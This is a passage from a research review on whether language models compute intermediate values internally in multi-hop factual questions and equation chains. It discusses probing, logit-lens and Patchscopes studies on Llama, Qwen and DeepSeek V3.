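A shortcut that adds the numbers strictly from left to right would fit both findings better. In Yu's original layout, the running totals are the values of the variables, so they are never negative. In the reversed example, the totals are −1, 4, 6, 1 and 9. Each total before the last is the answer minus one of the other values, and nearly half of all such differences are negative. Yu noticed in early tests that probes recovered negative results much less accurately, so Qwen may have more trouble with them. A left-to-right shortcut would also fail on subtracted variables. But to use this shortcut, Qwen would have to hold 3, 5 and 10 at positions or in a format that Yu's probes did not cover.

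Alternatively, Qwen may work out some variables at the ends of their lines, which it can't do when the equations are reversed. That would explain Yu's result, but not why subtracted variables cause so much trouble.

Probes at the end of each line could help decide between these explanations if the problems included subtracted variables. For example, if the fourth line were B=3−C, B would be −2, but the running total of the printed numbers would be 8. Including multiplication would also block the shortcut, as in the equation chains that *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses to test DeepSeek V3.

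## Multi-hop facts and equation chains: where intermediate values were found

A model can add a chain of numbers without computing the intermediate values, so failing to find them is weak evidence about how it works. Questions that join two facts are a clearer test. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model would normally have to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then look up his mother. Each lookup is called a hop, and Wonder, who connects the two facts but isn't named in the question, is called the bridge entity.

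### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately on 45,595 such prompts, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of the first token of Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller" and compared the scores. At the best layer, the score was higher with the right song in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

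The second test was whether the model makes use of the name. Let *R*(*h*) be the bridge entity's score at hidden state *h*, and let *C*(*h*) measure how closely the model's predictions match those it makes for the plain prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises *R* fastest and checked the sign of

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, C\big(h + \alpha \nabla R(h)\big)\right|_{\alpha=0} = \nabla C(h)\cdot\nabla R(h).$$

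A positive sign means that a stronger trace of Wonder brings the two sets of predictions closer together. Chance is again 50%, and the best layers reached 64%, 65% and 61% from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models were therefore better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it. Both tests succeeded on the same prompt about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

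Results varied widely around these averages. In 12 of the 52 kinds of question, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. The tests count only the direction of each change, not its size, so they can show that a route through the bridge entity exists but not how much the answer depends on it.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each hop happens. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model describe it. That prompt lists entries such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder, whose hidden state the researchers replace. If the model writes about John Lennon when given a state from "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they count the state as encoding him. They discarded questions that a model could still answer when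 the song or the word "performer" was missing.

In all six models tested, the bridge entity became readable in earlier layers than the answer did. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, for example, it appeared around layer 8, at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the answer appeared around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. However, the bridge entity was readable at that phrase for only 46% to 75% of the questions the models answered correctly.

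Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. They suspected that the second hop starts so late that the remaining layers do not contain the fact it needs. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and ran the model from there, so the information passed through the layers in between a second time. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

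In those figures, a question counts as rescued if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some rescues may be luck, and one has to know the answer to choose the pair. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what the method could achieve.

A model can also skip the bridge entity if its training text mentioned the first and last items together. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may say "United States" because that name often appears near hers. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first and last items never appeared in the same document. They then tested 41 models and scored each on the questions for which it could state both facts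 separately.

The best models answered more than 80% of these questions when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. When models wrote out their steps, accuracy was much higher and varied less with the type of bridge entity. The country figure comes from a small sample, since only 166 of the 7,232 questions had a country as the bridge, while 6,975 had a year. Still, the bridge entity was readable more often in the kinds of question that models answered well, as one would expect if they were using it. At the end of 2024, there was good evidence both that models sometimes use the bridge entity to reach the answer and that they often can't.

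### Longer chains and missing second hops

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that longer chains often break the order suggested by the 2024 results, in which models resolve earlier hops in earlier layers. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four hops, and analysed those where the model got both the question and every separate fact right. They compared the first layer where the final answer was readable at the end of the prompt with the first layer where the first bridge entity was readable at the subject (the item the question starts from). In Llama 3, the answer was readable in the earlier layer in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions, counting only questions where both items were readable in some layer (116 in the four-hop case).

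Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated items at once, sometimes including the final answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. If so, back-patching works by strengthening an early association with the answer and need not give the model extra time for a second hop.

Their evidence for this is mixed. In the unfiltered averages, the answer comes before the first bridge entity only in Llama 3, on four-hop questions. But when they disturbed early-layer states at the last few tokens, this affected the answer strongly in GPT-J and much less in Llama 3. So Llama 3 shows the inversion more clearly but depends less on the early signal. They also did not remove questions whose subject and answer occur together in ordinary text, so some of the early answers may be memorized pairs. For two-hop questions, the average order matched what Biran and colleagues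 had reported.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, could rule out memorized pairs because they trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own and 95% of the facts in two-hop examples as well. The model learned to answer new combinations of that 95% perfectly. Later in training it also improved on questions whose first fact came from the other 5%, but when the second fact came from that 5%, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained.

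The first hop succeeded. The logit lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5, and the model used it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that hidden state with one for the same entity taken from a different fact, the fully trained model usually still gave the right answer, but it did not when they used noise instead. They trace the failure to the upper layers. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. The upper layers learn to look up facts themselves only if two-hop examples require it.

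Zhang and colleagues then shared weights between the bottom four and top four layers, so that the second hop could use the same stored facts as the first. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both did. This supports Biran and colleagues' explanation for back-patching, though in a far smaller model.

Models also struggle when the prompt supplies all the facts, so where facts are stored cannot be the only difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a prompt of seven short sentences: three give birth years, three state that one person was born in the same year as another, and one asks a question. Guessing would score 33%. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most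 of that advantage.

### Why a lookup needs its middle value

A relation such as "mother of" is an arbitrary table of names. No rule merges "singer of" and "mother of" into one simpler operation, so a model that doesn't first identify the singer needs a separate table from songs to mothers. In the invented world of Zhang and colleagues, every entity has 20 facts, each leading to an entity with 20 more, so a table of all two-hop answers would need 800,000 entries, compared with 40,000 for the single facts.

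Additions and subtractions, by contrast, combine into a single operation that is no harder to store or carry out than the originals, so a model gains little from computing the intermediate value.

If a model reliably answers factual questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in its training text, it has very probably formed the bridge entity somewhere, and a method that doesn't find it has probably missed it. But a model that answers a sum may never have computed an intermediate result. Yu's failure to find intermediate values in Qwen is therefore compatible with the discovery of bridge entities in Llama.

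Yang and colleagues could rule out shortcuts based on memorized pairs by searching documents, but no search would rule out the signed-sum shortcut, because a model can apply it to numbers it has never seen together. Ruling out that shortcut requires changing the arithmetic operations.

### Equation chains answered directly

The closest later test of Yu's question, *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), does this. It gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Solving this one step at a time takes four operations, as in Yu's longest problems: 2 × 51 = 102, 102 − 21 = 81, 3 × 81 = 243 and 243 − 79 = 164. The prompts also define variables that the question doesn't need, so the model has to work out which ones to use.

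Adding the printed numbers with their signs does not give 164, but multiplication does not force the model through 81 either. Substituting the second equation into the question gives

$$3(2x - 21) - 79 = 6x - 142,$$

and 6 × 51 − 142 is also 164. Finding 81 inside the model would therefore be evidence that it takes the equations one at a time.

When DeepSeek V3 had to answer at once, it got 31% of the problems right. The logit lens at the answer position showed the chain's values in order, with the operands in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Yu had seen a similar sequence in Mistral, but only after training that model to drop its written steps. DeepSeek V3 had no such training, only five solved examples in the prompt. The logit lens is also less likely to be doing the arithmetic itself, because it isn't trained on these problems and so can't learn to turn 51 and 21 into 81.

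However, the evidence for direct answers is limited to one chart that averages over 500 problems and gives no rate for each value. The chart doesn't show how often the model passes through 81 on a single problem, or whether it does so more often when it answers correctly. The appendices show direct answers separately only for another task, adding the atomic numbers of two chemical elements. When the model was right, the sum was easy to read at the answer position, but the sum is the final answer. The intermediate values, the two atomic numbers, were only weakly readable.

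### Extra tokens before the answer

Brauer and colleagues inserted meaningless "filler" tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 25, between the question and the answer. This raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equation chains from 31% to as much as 61%. They cite a similar result from Ryan Greenblatt, who found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

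Filler adds positions but no layers. It can give the model more places to compute and store values, but it can't increase the number of operations the model can do in sequence in one pass. Filler placed before the question did not help, which is expected because those positions cannot attend to the question.

Brauer and colleagues then combined the logit lens readings from all the filler positions, using the second half of the model's layers, and ranked the numbers by how strongly they appeared. The middle value (81 in the example) was among the top two numbers in 82% of the 1,824 problems they tested, all of which the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often each value in the chain was among the top five.

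| Value | In the example | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Given number | 51 | 22% |
| After the first multiplication | 102 | 42% |
| Middle value | 81 | 95% |
| After the second multiplication | 243 | 86% |
| Answer | 164 | 65% |

The given number is the hardest to find, so the readings do not just repeat the prompt. The middle value was among the top five in readings from a different problem only 1.3% of the time.

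Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether the answer depends on this content. At each position, a transformer stores vectors that later positions read through attention. They replaced these vectors at all the filler positions with those from a second problem that asked for the same final calculation but had a different middle value. Across 409 pairs of problems, the second problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th among the model's candidates for the next token.

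The swap changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs but produced the second problem's answer in only 6%. When the answer changed, the swap had usually disrupted the calculation without redirecting it. The swap also replaced everything else at those positions, including any trace of the given number or of 243, so it does not isolate the effect of the middle value. It would help to add the control that Lin and colleagues used on their small model, in which different given numbers lead to the same middle value.

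None of these causal tests covers direct answers. Every swap in the main text and appendices replaces what the model stored at filler positions, which don't exist when it answers immediately. For direct answers, the ordered sequence of values has been observed but not tested causally. A matching test would swap a middle-layer hidden state at the answer position between problems with different intermediate values.

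### What differs from Yu's setup

The two experiments ask nearly the same question of a prompted general model, but they differ in several ways at once.

| | Yu | *Reading Between the Dots* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion active per token |
| Operations | Adding and subtracting | Multiplying by 2 or 3, then adding or subtracting |
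| Prompt | Instruction to answer directly | The same, plus five solved examples |
| Irrelevant variables | No | Yes |
| Readout | Linear probes trained on 1,600 problems | Logit lens, with no training |
| Correct direct answers | 65% on five-step problems | 31% |

Any of these differences could explain why the values appeared in one model and hardly at all in the other. The multiplication may have mattered most, because it removes the easiest way to reach the answer without computing the middle value. But the larger model might form intermediate results in Yu's problems too, and Yu's probes might have missed a signal in Qwen that the logit lens would show. Testing DeepSeek V3 on Yu's additions and subtractions, with the same solved-example format and readout, would separate the effect of the problems from that of the model.
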